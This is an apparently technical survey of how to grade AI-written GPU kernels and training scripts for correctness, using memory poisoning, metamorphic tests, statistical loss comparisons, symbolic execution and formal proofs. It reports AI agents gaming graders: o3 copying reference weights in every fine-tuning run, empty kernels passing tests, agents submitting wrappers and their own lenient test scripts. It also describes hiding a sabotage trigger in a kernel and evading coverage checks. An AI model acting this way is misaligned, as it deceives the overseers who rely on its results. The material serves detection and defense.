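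Guard regions can also expose stray reads. Suppose a kernel should add 3, 1 and 4 but also reads the memory location after them. It returns the correct sum, 8, if that location holds 0, but returns 1,008 if the grader has put 1,000 there.

NaN is a natural value to fill the memory outside the arrays with because it spreads through most arithmetic, but functions such as CUDA's fmaxf discard it. It is more reliable to run the candidate twice with different fillers and require identical outputs, since memory outside the arrays should never affect the result. This misses a kernel that reads past the end of an array and then discards the value. Compute Sanitizer can report such a read, but it may miss one that stays within a large block of memory allocated by PyTorch. PyTorch has a setting that allocates every array separately, which makes these reads easier to detect.

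Some kernels request memory for the output and add partial sums to it without first setting it to zero. New GPU memory often contains zeros, so such a kernel may pass its first test and fail later, when it receives memory that has already been used. Just before running the candidate, the grader can allocate most of the free GPU memory from within the candidate's process, fill it with junk and release it. PyTorch will then tend to give that memory to the candidate. As with guard values, two runs with different junk should give the same output.

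Poisoning also helps detect kernels that do nothing. Two of the 100 kernels that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote for RESOLVE were empty, yet both had passed KernelBench's tests. The tester detected them in its first pass because they didn't access memory. One was supposed to compute ELU, which changes only negative numbers, and the other hardtanh, which replaces numbers below −1 with −1 and numbers above 1 with 1.

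Vedadi Gargary and colleagues don't explain how the empty kernels passed. They may have returned memory that still held the reference's answer, a pattern that the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab has often seen. Poisoning the memory exposes this. A program that returned its input would also have passed, because both functions leave numbers between 0 and 1, KernelBench's usual inputs, unchanged. Testing with negative or large inputs exposes such a program. Counting memory accesses catches an empty kernel in either case, since a kernel that computes ELU must read the input and write the output.

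Libraries that people trust have memory errors too. *Hunting CUDA Bugs at Scale with cuFuzz* reports 43 previously unknown bugs in 14 CUDA programs, including illegal memory accesses, reads of uninitialized memory and data races. Of these bugs, 19 were in commercial libraries. *GPU-Fuzz* (2026) looks for memory errors in deep-learning frameworks, which most references run on. A grader should therefore run its memory checks on the reference first. If the reference fails a check, the same failure in a candidate that calls the same library isn't evidence against the agent.

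### Inputs and state that change

The program from KernelMutate that overwrote its input called PyTorch's relu_ function. The underscore means the function stores its result in the input array, whereas the reference's relu creates a new array. Li and colleagues ran both programs on a matrix of 4,096 by 393,216 numbers, many of them negative. Afterwards, about half of the 1.6 billion entries in the first program's input had changed, by as much as 5,767.

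To detect this, the grader copies the input before the run and compares the two afterwards. A full copy of this matrix takes 6.4 gigabytes, which may not fit on the GPU beside everything else. The grader can instead keep the copy in the computer's main memory or store only a hash, which is enough because the input must stay exactly the same.

Some state is supposed to change during a call. In training, for example, batch normalization updates running averages of its inputs, and a faster version has to update them too. Li and colleagues therefore compared the returned values, the inputs and the module's stored state between the candidate and the reference after each call. A task's designer may also permit overwriting to save memory, but a candidate shouldn't do it otherwise.

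State kept between calls can also cause errors. Suppose a candidate converts a layer's weights to a 16-bit format on its first call and reuses the converted copy from then on. This is a sensible optimization for fixed weights, but if the weights change, as in training, the candidate keeps using the old ones. New inputs alone don't reveal the problem, so the grader also has to change the weights between calls. It should write the new values into the same memory, because a candidate may check only whether the array's address has changed.

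A short sequence of calls can detect several of these faults. The grader runs the candidate on input A and keeps the returned array, then runs it on input B, and then on A again. The result for B should match the reference. The first result for A should be unchanged, which it won't be if the candidate reuses one output buffer for every call. The second result for A should match the first. If it doesn't, the call on B may have changed stored state, such as a counter that the candidate doesn't reset.

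### Peak memory

A correct kernel can still be useless if it needs more memory than the user has. Agents can often make a kernel faster by using more memory, for instance by storing rearranged copies of the data, and KernelBench's score doesn't account for the extra memory.

Zhang and colleagues added a measurement of peak memory to *KernelBench-Verified*. They reset PyTorch's memory counter, ran the kernel once, waited for the GPU to finish and read the most memory PyTorch had allocated at any moment. They found that 28% of GPT-5.5's correct kernels used more memory than the PyTorch version.

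GPT-5.5's kernels used less memory than PyTorch on 82% of the single operations and 64% of the sequences of operations. Much of the saving came from fusing several operations into one kernel, which avoids storing the intermediate arrays. On whole networks, the kernels used less memory in only 36% of cases and averaged about 14% more than PyTorch.

Using less memory didn't necessarily make a kernel faster. Fusion saves time when moving data is the bottleneck, but in many of the larger tasks the GPU spends most of its time on arithmetic. PyTorch's counter measures the memory a program reserves, not the data it moves, so it can't replace a profiler.

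The counter doesn't include memory that a candidate requests directly from CUDA instead of through PyTorch. A grader can catch this by also monitoring the GPU's total free memory. The task can then set a limit, such as 10% above the reference's peak, and the grader can reject any kernel that exceeds it, even if it is faster.

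## Checking optimized training scripts

A training script repeats a few operations thousands of times. In each step, the forward pass runs a model on a batch of examples and computes the loss, a measure of the model's errors. The backward pass then computes the gradient, which shows how the loss would change with each weight, and an optimizer uses the gradient to adjust the weights. Each step starts from the result of the previous one, so a rounding difference in the first step can grow into clearly different weights by the end. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang et al., 2026) cites an experiment in which identical runs with fixed random seeds differed in accuracy by up to 2.9 percentage points. A reference run may also take hours, which is too long to repeat for every attempt.

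### The fine-tuning task

In the RE-Bench task on which o3 cheated in every run, the agent must speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model on four H100 GPUs. The grader sums the absolute differences between the candidate's final weights and the reference's, and the total must be below 5.3.

The limit on how far the final weights can be from the reference rules out many changes that would be reasonable elsewhere. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) describes an agent that exceeded this limit when it tried larger batches and later found a valid solution by trial and error.

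But the check compares only the final weights, so an agent that can read the reference's weights can copy them and skip the training. A participant in an AI safety course later repeated METR's experiment with o3 on the public version of the task, using a language model to judge the runs, and it flagged all ten as cheating. Telling o3 that it couldn't copy the reference model made no difference, nor did a longer, clearer prompt. Warning that cheating would lead to disqualification reduced the number of flagged runs to three out of ten, but o3 went back to cheating when the prompt presented the task as a colleague's request for help. The drop from ten to three is unlikely to be chance, though the participant had checked the judge on only a few examples.

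A grader shouldn't rely on a warning. As with kernels, it can hide the reference's results and choose fresh data and a seed after the agent submits. Preparing several reference runs in advance avoids a long wait. The grader's developers should also check that the weights fail before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning often changes weights very little, and if the total change is below the limit, a script that does nothing will pass. A limit on the total also allows a single weight to be wrong by 5.

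### Comparing one step

It takes less compute to start with a tiny model that has the same kinds of layers and compare a single training step, before small differences grow.

The grader checks the data first, because it can compare the data exactly and without a GPU. Both scripts should produce the same tokens and the same loss mask, which marks the tokens that count toward the loss. Wen and colleagues, who test training software at Amazon, found that one framework's mask for the model GLM-5.3-Flash left out the token that ends a reply. The model therefore didn't learn when to stop, although its loss fell as usual.

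Next, both scripts run one forward and backward pass from the same weights. Wen and colleagues compare the gradients separately for each group of layers, using

s = ‖g − g_ref‖ / ‖g_ref‖

where g is the candidate's gradient, g_ref is the reference's, and ‖g‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. They measure how much s varies between two runs of the unchanged script, and how much it changes when the reference uses 16-bit numbers instead of single precision. A group fails if its s is more than four times the larger of these two values.

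s was at most 3.44 times that value in runs without known defects and at least 4.35 times that value in runs that failed because of a known defect. The gap is narrow, and the 4.35 figure excludes any defects that passed.

One bug they found multiplied the gradient of some normalization weights by eight when the model ran on eight GPUs. For those weights alone, s would be 7. Comparing the weights after the optimizer step could miss this bug, because Adam, the most common optimizer for language models, largely cancels constant factors. Its first update to a weight with gradient g is approximately

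−η·g / (|g| + ε)

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps, and ε is a small constant, usually 10⁻⁸. Multiplying g by eight barely changes the result. Yet if rounding changes g from 10⁻⁷ to −10⁻⁷, the update changes from −0.91η to 0.91η. The grader should therefore compare the gradients first, then give both optimizers the same gradients and compare their updates.

The second comparison can catch an optimizer that works at too low a precision. Wen and colleagues describe a script that stored its weights in BF16 and used a learning rate of 0.000005. BF16 numbers near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart, so such a small update rounds away. Of the sampled weights that should have changed in a step, 92% kept their old values, but the loss looked normal.

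Agents make this kind of change on their own. In *ForgeTrain* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote training software from scratch, with an established framework as the reference. When the researchers removed their system of checks, the agent reduced the optimizer's precision from 32 bits to BF16 to gain speed.

With the checks in place, the agent's software first had to reproduce the reference's activations, gradients and optimizer state bit for bit. After that, the agent could change the order of the arithmetic as long as training quality held up. Exact matching makes errors easy to locate, but it is a poor final requirement. In another experiment, He and colleagues removed the rule that defined acceptable training quality. The agent kept requiring exact agreement and used about 37% of the GPUs' peak arithmetic rate, compared with 46.1% under the full system.

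### Relations between training runs

Some errors appear only when the script saves its state, splits a batch or runs on several devices. The grader can test for these with metamorphic relations, mostly on the same tiny model.

| Relation | Conditions | Typical bug exposed |
|---|---|---|
| A step with a learning rate of zero leaves the weights unchanged | Weight decay and other updates to the model's state are off | Weights that change outside the optimizer or during saving |
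| Gradients accumulated over small batches equal the gradient of one large batch | No dropout, fixed batch-normalization statistics, clipping only after the last small batch | Wrong averaging |
| A resumed run matches an unbroken one | The checkpoint includes all training state, and the kernels are deterministic | Lost counters, repeated data |
| The number of devices changes only the rounding | Same total batch, no dropout, batch statistics shared across devices | Wrongly combined gradients |

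Dropout sets randomly chosen values to zero during training. Splitting a batch differently can assign the random choices to different examples, so the grader should turn dropout off. Batch normalization uses the average and variance of the current batch, so its output also depends on the split. If the values 1, 3, 5 and 7 form one batch, subtracting the average takes 4 from each, but if the script splits them into two batches, it takes 2 from the first pair and 6 from the second. Both results are correct for their batches. Mixture-of-experts layers that drop tokens can also give different results when the batch is split differently.

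**Zero learning rate.** Wen and colleagues train for one step at a learning rate of zero, export the model and require its weights to match the original checkpoint exactly. This exposes many errors in converting between file formats, but a loading error can go undetected if the export reverses it. One framework transposed a weight matrix in every expert while loading OpenAI's model gpt-oss-20b. The matrices were square, so transposing them didn't change their shape. The first loss was 17.08 instead of 1.48, so the grader should compare the first loss too. A script that never updates its weights also passes this test, so another test should confirm that a positive learning rate changes them.

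**Accumulated gradients.** A script that can't fit a large batch in memory can process smaller batches in turn and combine their gradients. If two batches contain n₁ and n₂ tokens that count toward the loss, and their average gradients are g₁ and g₂, the correct combination is

g = (n₁g₁ + n₂g₂) / (n₁ + n₂)

A common mistake is to average g₁ and g₂ equally instead of weighting them by token count. The loss needs the same weighting. If the average loss is 2 on a batch of 100 tokens and 1 on a batch of 900, the correct overall loss is 1.1, but equal weighting gives 1.5. The test needs batches with different token counts, because batches of equal length would hide the mistake.

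**Resuming.** The grader can compare an uninterrupted ten-step training run with an otherwise identical run that saves after five steps and continues in a new process. The checkpoint has to contain the optimizer's state, the learning-rate schedule, the position in the data and the state of the random number generators. The test should save while the learning rate is changing, because a failure to restore the schedule might not show up if the rate is constant.

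In one case, Wen and colleagues found that the optimizer's step count was lost when training resumed. Adam uses this count to correct its running averages early in training. With its usual settings, resetting the count late in a run shrinks the next update to about a third of its proper size. The resumed run's loss differed from an unbroken run's by up to 3.7%, while unbroken runs differed from each other by at most 0.02%. If a script isn't deterministic, the grader can check that the state just after loading exactly matches the state at saving.

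**Number of devices.** When several GPUs hold copies of the same weights, the copies must also stay identical. In 2022, while Hugging Face was training the large language model BLOOM-176B on 384 GPUs, the copies of certain weights drifted apart. According to *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a bug had limited some gradients on only the first GPU. The loss looked normal, and nobody noticed the problem for ten days.

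All four relations hold for a script that uses the wrong learning rate throughout, so the grader still needs the reference. They also don't show that the script performs every step of the full run. To test that, the grader can require ten evenly spaced checkpoints, then choose a few of the intervals at random afterwards and replay them with the reference. If the candidate faked five of the ten intervals, replaying four would miss all five 2.4% of the time. The grader should set the tolerance by replaying the same intervals several times with the reference.

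### Inferring the rules automatically

*TFCheck* (2019) presented checks for training programs and tested them on four known buggy programs, seven mutants and four programs written to imitate common problems. *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs* (2022) presented TheDeepChecker, which takes its checks from a catalog of common mistakes. *torchtest2* (2026) explains that these checks include whether the initial loss has the expected value and whether the model can learn a single batch. For instance, a language model that gives 50,000 possible tokens equal probability should have an initial loss of ln(50,000), or about 10.8.

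Jiang and colleagues built TrainCheck to infer such rules automatically. It records function calls and weight changes in trusted example programs, then looks for relationships that hold throughout and the conditions under which they hold. For BLOOM, the relevant rule was that weights must match across GPUs if each GPU is supposed to hold a full copy. TrainCheck inferred this rule from a run on only two GPUs.

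The researchers reproduced 20 real training errors that had raised no error message. TrainCheck detected 18 of them within one training step, while methods that monitored the loss, accuracy and gradient size found two. Six of the 20 came from the set of errors that had guided TrainCheck's design, so the test was not fully independent. TrainCheck also helped find six new bugs. In one, a user had created the optimizer before preparing the model for several GPUs, so the optimizer held outdated weights and the model never learned.

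For that bug, TrainCheck reported 100 violations, of which 48 were irrelevant. Some arose only because the example program used a dropout rate of 0.5. A person can dismiss these quickly, but a grader that failed a candidate for any violation would reject correct scripts. TrainCheck also interferes with PyTorch's compiler and can't analyze code in lower-level languages, and optimized scripts often use both.

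Wen and colleagues rely on a reference and fixed rules instead. In September and October 2026, their system found 61 problems across three frameworks and five models, including 32 that caused no visible failure. Checks of individual parts found 29 of those 32 first, and full training runs found only one first. At least 16 of the 32 were in runs that passed the system's checks for stable training, which didn't compare the loss with a reference run. That comparison would have exposed some of the problems, such as the initial loss of 17.08. But *TTrace* (2025) describes a bug that left both the loss and the size of the gradients close to the reference's for many steps.

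Wen and colleagues also mention D³, a tool that applies metamorphic testing to the training software itself. It trains randomly generated models under different multi-GPU settings and checks that each result matches that of non-distributed training.

### How many runs a loss comparison needs

If an optimization changes the arithmetic substantially, or changes the training method, the grader eventually has to compare final losses. *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026), an account of work on the nanogpt speedrun, puts the variation between seeds at about 0.0014 nats, the unit of the loss. Suppose the standard deviation σ is 0.0015 and the grader wants to detect a difference δ of 0.001. With n runs of each script, it needs approximately

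n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²·σ²/δ² ≈ 36

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size.

| Runs of each script | Difference detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0059 |
| 8 | 0.0021 |
| 36 | 0.0010 |
| 144 | 0.0005 |

The speedrun's record in late October 2025 took 2.345 minutes, so 72 runs at that speed would take less than three hours. The same number of runs of a three-hour script would take nine days. The grader can save time by reusing reference runs. If it already has 100, it needs only 22 runs of the candidate.

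A candidate script can be worse than the reference even when a test finds no significant difference between them. With two runs of each script, a candidate whose loss is 0.002 too high would go undetected about three times in four. It is safer to accept the candidate only if the data rule out a loss more than 0.001 worse than the reference's. If the risk of accepting a script exactly 0.001 worse is set at 5%, an equally good script has an 80% chance of passing with 28 runs of each script.

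The speedrun also requires contributors to submit enough runs to show, at a significance level of 0.01, that their average loss is no higher than 3.28, according to its project page, *Modded-NanoGPT*. If the standard deviation is 0.0015, eight runs would have to average about 3.2784 or lower, and a script with a true average of 3.279 would need about 26 runs for an 80% chance of qualifying.

However, the contest waived this requirement for changes that only made the system faster and didn't alter the learning method. Records 22 to 25 used the waiver. Later tests showed that records 23 and 24, and probably the other two, averaged 3.281, which is 0.001 above the limit. The organizer thought the likely cause was their own earlier change to the constants for 8-bit arithmetic, and let the records stand. A grader of optimized code can't grant this waiver, because its job is to check changes that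 aren't supposed to affect learning. *record submissions*, the rules of a similar contest, includes the same waiver.

A grader can reject a bad candidate without dozens of runs. *modded nanoGPT WR* tried each idea once, which eliminated about a third of them, and tested most of the others with eight runs. One idea missed the target by 0.04, which was obvious from a single run. But a grader shouldn't accept a candidate the first time the average looks good, because checking the data repeatedly increases the chance of a false accept.

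The grader should also choose the seeds. The best of eight runs will be about 0.002 below the average by luck, so an agent that picks its own seed can appear to improve the script without changing it. Prime Intellect describes a version of the speedrun that requires results to pass a noise threshold to prevent this.

He and colleagues compared only one long run on each side for three of their engines. For one model, the final losses were 1.3227 and 1.3226, but for another they were 0.845 and 0.861. Average scores on later benchmarks differed by less than one point, though one model scored 4.7 points lower than its counterpart on a reasoning test and 3.5 points higher on a programming test. Without repeated runs, we can't tell how much the software contributed to these differences.

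### Errors of research judgment

A script can pass all of these tests and still support a wrong conclusion. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), agents train small language models to score as high as possible on a benchmark that they can query while they work. One benchmark is AIME 2025, a 30-question mathematics contest. Suppose an agent makes 20 versions of a model, each with a 40% chance of answering any given question correctly. The average version gets 12 right, but the best will get about 17. Reporting the best score would overstate the model's ability even if the training code were correct. The evaluator needs a separate test set that the agent can't query.

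An agent can also change the research question. If the task is to study full fine-tuning, training a small set of added weights may reach the same loss much faster, but the result won't show how full fine-tuning behaves. This change might pass a comparison of losses but would fail a comparison of final weights.

Claims can also be broader than the tests supporting them. He et al. report that their agents' software was 4.7% to 33.2% faster than the reference at matched training quality, but the engines they put through long training runs were only about 3% to 10% faster than their references. The faster engines had to pass shorter quality checks, although He et al. argue that some errors become visible only over a long run.

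## Checking all inputs by symbolic execution or proof

Even well-chosen tests can miss an input on which a candidate fails. Symbolic execution avoids sampling by running a program on symbols instead of numbers, so each output becomes a formula in the inputs. If one program returns (x + y)² and another returns x² + 2xy + y², algebra shows that they agree for every x and y.

Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels*, used this method to compare pairs of GPU kernels. One of their examples is softmax. For a row with the entries a and b, the textbook version's first output is

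e^a / (e^a + e^b)

Fast attention kernels read the row once, keeping a running maximum and a running sum. With M = max(a, b), their first output is

e^(a−M) / (e^(a−M) + e^(b−M))

Multiplying the top and bottom by e^M gives the textbook formula, so the two versions agree on every such row.

Volta, a tool by Driscoll and colleagues, executes the threads in one fixed order and records which memory each thread reads and writes between barriers. They proved that if Volta finds no data race or deadlock in that order, every other order gives the same formulas. For the kernels it supports, Volta's check therefore covers the rare thread timings that repeated runs can miss.

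Volta requires fixed array sizes, and the input values must not affect which branch a thread takes or which address it uses. Most neural-network operations meet these conditions, but an embedding lookup doesn't, because it reads a row whose number is part of the input. Volta also treats floating-point numbers as real numbers and ignores rounding.

### One output position at a time

A kernel can have millions of outputs, and comparing a long formula for each one may take too long. Biberstein and colleagues therefore start with a few. Write A(x)[ℓ] for program A's output at position ℓ when the input is x. Programs A and B are equivalent if

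A(x)[ℓ] = B(x)[ℓ] for every x and every ℓ

A test fixes x and compares every position. Their tool, DIRIGO, fixes ℓ and looks for any x that makes the programs differ there. This works well if a typical bug needs an unusual input to show up but then affects many positions. DIRIGO takes four steps:

1. It runs both programs several times and records their PyTorch operations and kernel launches.
2. It turns each kernel's compiled code into formulas. The thread's index is a symbol too, so one formula can describe thousands of threads. DIRIGO splits the threads into groups only where they take different branches, and the median kernel needed three groups.
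3. It picks an output position and works backward to the inputs that affect it. With the position fixed, the index arithmetic reduces to constants.
4. It passes the two formulas to a solver, which searches for input values that make them differ or proves that there are none.

This is how DIRIGO can expose the missing half-sum that GELU hides from random tests.

Biberstein and colleagues ran DIRIGO on 6,988 AI-written programs for KernelBench's sequences of operations. All of them had passed differential testing.

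| Outcome | Programs |
|---|---|
| Bug found | 600 |
| No bug at the positions checked (at least five) | 3,341 |
| Out of time | 1,175 |
| Unsupported | 1,872 |

DIRIGO found 97.3% of the 600 bugs within two minutes. It detected 374 of them while building the formulas, mostly data races, misused warp instructions and stray memory accesses. The other 226 were programs that computed the wrong function, and DIRIGO confirmed each by running both programs on an input the solver found. The total excludes 221 mismatches that it couldn't confirm this way. In longer runs, DIRIGO proved 1,646 programs correct at every position, but for some programs a full check would take years.

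The collection contains many near-copies. For example, the 135 buggy programs that dropped, added or reordered an operation all came from three tasks. So the 600 bugs don't show that 8.6% of AI-written kernels in general are wrong.

Of the 226 wrong computations, 218 showed up at the first position DIRIGO tried. This supports the idea behind the method, but only for bugs that DIRIGO found. One bug affected about one position in a thousand. DIRIGO found it after checking 1,289 positions, even though it starts with places where kernels often go wrong, such as the edges of blocks. Similar bugs could remain in programs it only partly checked.

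### What real arithmetic reveals and hides

DIRIGO shares Volta's main assumptions that input values can't affect the control flow and that floating-point numbers behave like real numbers. Without rounding, a checker needs no tolerance, so it can find errors too small for a test to catch.

Vu and Tan give an example from the FlagGems library. A normalization kernel stores r = 1/√(v + ε), where v is the variance, and later recovers v from r. The correct formula is 1/r² − ε, but the kernel adds ε instead of subtracting it and gets v + 2ε. With v = 1 and ε = 0.00001, the result is 1.00002, an error well within KernelBench's tolerance.

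Vu and Tan judged that a tester who tried every possible input would find only 47 of their 82 bugs. Most of the other 35 depend on leftover memory, thread timing, writes outside the output or differences within the tolerance. A grader that also uses guard regions, junk-filled memory and repeated runs should find more.

The tool RACER checked 2,408 library kernels against a reference or another configuration of the same kernel. For 1,698 of them, it proved equivalence for at least one tested shape and found nothing suspicious for the others. It returned no verdict for 499 because they used something it doesn't model.

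Treating numbers as reals can also give an unhelpful verdict, in either direction:

| Candidate | Equal to the reference over the reals? | Behavior in single precision |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax that doesn't subtract the largest entry | Yes | Overflows on large inputs |
| Variance as the average square minus the squared average | Yes | Can lose every useful digit |
| FlagGems kernel that adds ε instead of subtracting it | No | Error often within the tolerance |
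| Sigmoid with a Taylor series in place of the exponential | No | May be accurate enough |

Rounding can also be checked. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes a checker that reconstructs how compiled kernels combine numbers and certifies that two kernels give identical bits. Hardware runs agreed with its certificates across more than 50,000 compiled configurations. This could help when an agent changes only a tuning setting, but most optimized kernels deliberately add numbers in a new order, which can change the resulting bits.

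### Rewriting a kernel before proving it

Many fast kernels use features, such as background copies, that verification tools don't model. Vedadi Gargary and colleagues get around this in RESOLVE by proving facts about simpler programs. If a candidate passes their determinism tester but doesn't match the reference bit for bit, three stages follow:

1. An agent rewrites the candidate and the reference with as little concurrency as possible, usually for a single thread. Each rewrite must return the same bits as its original on every test input.
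2. Agents translate both rewrites into Kuiper, a language for GPU programs with machine-checked proofs, and compare the bits again.
3. Agents write a specification from the reference alone, then prove that both Kuiper programs meet it.

The comparisons in the first two stages need no tolerance because each rewrite must round the same way as its original. Only the proof relates programs that round differently. Suppose the floating-point numbers f, g and h approximate the real numbers x, y and z. Then f + (g + h) and (f + g) + h may differ, but Kuiper's rules allow a proof that both approximate x + y + z.

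The specification has to state which real number each output approximates, because two programs could both meet a vaguer specification and still compute different functions. RESOLVE does not automatically check that specifications do this, so the researchers read every specification themselves.

The researchers took 14 KernelBench kernels through all the stages, and 11 passed. Two others used assembly instructions for fast approximations or special rounding that Kuiper didn't yet support. The researchers expect support for these to be easy to add. The remaining kernel was a sigmoid that replaced the exponential with a Taylor series. The two functions aren't algebraically equal, so equivalence couldn't be proved, although the kernel may be accurate enough to use.

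RESOLVE also validated three versions of a fused kernel for language models that used hardware features Kuiper can't handle. It had less success with the mega-kernels. The researchers couldn't specify how FlashMoE picks the highest-scoring expert, because a tiny rounding difference can change the choice when scores are nearly tied. They couldn't simplify LUCE because its matrix instructions need 128 threads to work together, and their method handles at most 32.

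The proof covers only the Kuiper programs, which are rewrites of the original kernels. Tests check that each rewrite matches its original, but if the two differ on an untested input, the conclusion about the original may be false.

### Writing the kernel and its proof together

Martínez and Sorensen avoided the rewriting step by having agents write kernels in Kuiper from the start. Kuiper's tools then generate the CUDA code. The agents produced verified solutions to all 100 of KernelBench's single-operation tasks.

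For 14 tasks, including ReLU, the specification determines the exact floating-point result. The other 86 solutions are correct only over the real numbers. These counts come from the paper's main text, but its appendix table marks 22 solutions as exact.

Proving that code is correct over the real numbers does not bound its rounding error. KernelBench rejected the textbook matrix-vector kernel for a difference of 53.5 and passed the version with Kahan summation, although both meet the same specification over the reals.

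The collection still lacks a few technical proofs about which parts of the GPU can access which data, and its kernels are slower than hand-tuned CUDA. It shows that agents can write verified kernels for simple operations, but not that they can make them fast. But it goes well beyond ProofWright, an earlier system that adds proofs to finished CUDA code. According to Martínez and Sorensen, ProofWright proved memory safety and freedom from races for 74% of these tasks, but proved that the code computes the right function for only 14%.

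Early on, the agents also cheated by submitting wrappers that called PyTorch, code that bypassed the verified kernel, and test scripts with their own tolerances. A proof about a kernel doesn't show that a submission is correct if the submission never runs that kernel, so a grader that accepts proofs still has to isolate the candidate and trace what it executes.

### Proofs in Lean and VerCors

Two systems from autumn 2026 prove facts about ordinary GPU code with Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof. *LARK* describes one for CUDA, AMD's equivalent HIP, and PTX, the assembly-like language that CUDA compiles to. Its developers defined in Lean what each GPU operation does and compared the definitions with real hardware. Fixed software generates the theorem statement for each kernel, so the agents that write the proof can't weaken it.

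Using the model GLM 5.3, LARK proved 10 of 12 single-operation kernels correct in PTX and HIP, and 9 in CUDA. Using Claude Opus 5.5, it proved all five fused kernels correct. It also proved nine of ten kernels adapted from published libraries correct. The tenth, a softmax kernel, has a race in which one thread reads a value while another overwrites it. The kernel then discards the value, so the race is harmless on current systems, but LARK rejects any kernel with a race.

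LARK rejected all 42 mutants of verified kernels. This is good evidence that it doesn't certify wrong code, but a rejection doesn't prove that a kernel is wrong. On the single-operation tasks, proofs failed only because the attempts or budget ran out. A grader should record such a candidate as unproved and judge it by another method.

In *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*, Browne, Lee and Salvi (2026) reason about single-precision numbers instead of reals. A fixed compiler translates the CUDA kernel into a sequential Lean program, and a solver or an agent proves that that program returns the same values as the PyTorch reference. The translation assumes that the kernel has no data races. VerCors, a verifier for parallel programs, checks that assumption separately, along with memory safety.

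Each model had up to five valid attempts at 30 KernelBench tasks, all chosen from those that the compiler supports.

| Model | Passed Lean | Passed VerCors | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 30 | 23 | 22 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18 | 23 | 11 |

The Lean check can catch very small differences. One kernel by Opus 5 applied ReLU by replacing y with zero only if y < 0. When y was negative zero, the kernel returned negative zero, while the reference returns positive zero. Changing the condition to y ≤ 0 fixed this, but the automatic prover couldn't prove the new version equivalent, so the model had to find another way to write it.

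Working with exact single-precision values also limits which optimizations can pass. Browne and colleagues' specification for matrix multiplication fixes the order of addition, so an accurate kernel that splits the sum among threads would generally fail. Their proofs leave functions such as the exponential undefined and require both programs to call the same function on the same argument. The result therefore holds on real hardware only if PyTorch's and the kernel's exponential functions return identical values.

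### A candidate with a hidden trigger

Martínez and Sorensen argue that testing can't stop an agent that deliberately hides a fault. The agent could write a correct softmax kernel that also checks its input for a particular value and runs different code if that value is present. Suppose the trigger is one exact bit pattern in each of the first two entries. A single-precision number has 2³² possible bit patterns, so a random pair would match with probability 2⁻⁶⁴, or about 5 × 10⁻²⁰, and a billion random tests would almost certainly miss the fault.

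Such a trigger doesn't make a kernel faster, so an agent that only seeks a high score has no reason to add one, but an agent trying to sabotage the work that depends on its code might. Ordinary bugs can take the same form. The hardshrink kernel that Vu and Tan found was wrong only at inputs exactly equal to its threshold. A solver can find such a case by searching for values where x ≥ 0.5 and x > 0.5 differ.

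A coverage check would flag a branch that runs only for the hidden value, but an agent can avoid writing that branch by multiplying the unwanted change by a comparison that equals zero for every other input.

Symbolic execution handles many of these cases, but each tool leaves gaps. RACER rejects kernels whose control flow depends on input values, which would include any kernel that branches on a hidden value. This protects a grader only if the grader also rejects those kernels, and RACER rejected about a fifth of the library kernels. DIRIGO starts from recorded runs, so it could miss a trigger in the code that launches the kernels if none of those runs set it off.

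RESOLVE has a different weakness. If the agent that simplifies the candidate leaves out the trigger, the simplified version still matches the candidate on every test, and the proof covers a harmless program. A careful agent might notice the suspicious code and report it, but the procedure doesn't guarantee that.

Proofs over the reals can't replace floating-point tests, because they also miss bugs that appear only in floating-point arithmetic. For example, a kernel might multiply x by 2¹⁰⁰ and then by 2⁻¹⁰⁰, which changes nothing over the reals. In single precision, the first product overflows once x reaches 2²⁸, or about 268 million, and the kernel returns infinity. A proof over the reals would accept this kernel, but a single test with a large enough finite input would expose the bug.

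Martínez and Sorensen acknowledge that a proof still requires trust in the specification, the proof checker, the compiler and the model of the hardware. An agent can also attack the proof by weakening the specification or by inserting a command that makes the verifier accept a step without proof. Martínez and Sorensen scan for such commands, and a person reviews each solution. They still prefer proofs because every kernel relies on the same tools, and specifications are short enough to review once and reuse.

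Their agents test each kernel before trying to prove it correct, because testing takes much less work to show that a kernel is wrong. A grader can also test first, then attempt proofs only for the fastest candidates that pass.

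## Measuring a grader's misses, false alarms and cost

A grader is also a program and can be wrong, so its developers should measure how many faulty candidates it accepts and how many correct ones it rejects before they rely on its verdicts. For this they need programs they know to be correct or faulty. They can get these by planting faults in correct programs, collecting known bugs and known-correct programs, or having people judge a sample of candidates without seeing the grader's verdicts.

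### Planted faults

Mutation testing plants one fault in each of several copies of a program, called mutants, and counts how many the grader rejects. A mutant that passes is hard to interpret because some changes don't affect the program's behavior. Suppose a kernel starts exactly n threads, numbered from 0 to n − 1, and a mutation changes the condition i < n to i ≤ n, where i is the thread number. No thread has the number n, so the mutant behaves like the original on every input, and accepting it is correct.

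For KernelMutate, Li and colleagues ran their 1,646 mutants on five random inputs with a tolerance of 0.01. When a mutant passed, they searched for an input on which its output differed from the original's by more than the tolerance. They tried up to 32 inputs at first, and up to 103 if none of those produced such a difference.

| What happened to the mutant | Number |
|---|---|
| Unusable | 571 |
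| Caught by the five random inputs | 539 |
| Missed, but later shown to differ from the original | 77 |
| Known to be harmless | 9 |
| Unresolved | 450 |

Most of the unusable mutants (441) came from 22 kernels that failed the comparison with the reference before anyone changed them. A tester should therefore always run the original program first.

The five random inputs missed 77 of the 616 mutants known to differ, or 12.5%. That rate excludes the 450 unresolved mutants. If all 450 were real faults, the miss rate would be 527 out of 1,066, or 49%. Some of the unresolved mutants are probably harmless, and others probably change the output too little to notice. For example, one type of mutation multiplied a constant by 1.01 or 0.99, and the resulting change can easily stay within a 1% tolerance.

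Du and colleagues left much less unresolved. Of their 10,303 mutants, 8,253 compiled and differed from the original and from one another. The researchers found inputs that exposed 7,384 of these, and KernelBench's original check missed 16.9% of those. Even if the 869 unexposed mutants were all real faults, the miss rate would rise only to 25.7%.

The average hides large differences between kinds of fault.

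| Kind of fault | Mutants | Missed by KernelBench's check |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, such as + changed to − | 3,349 | 8.7% |
| Indexing | 749 | 14.4% |
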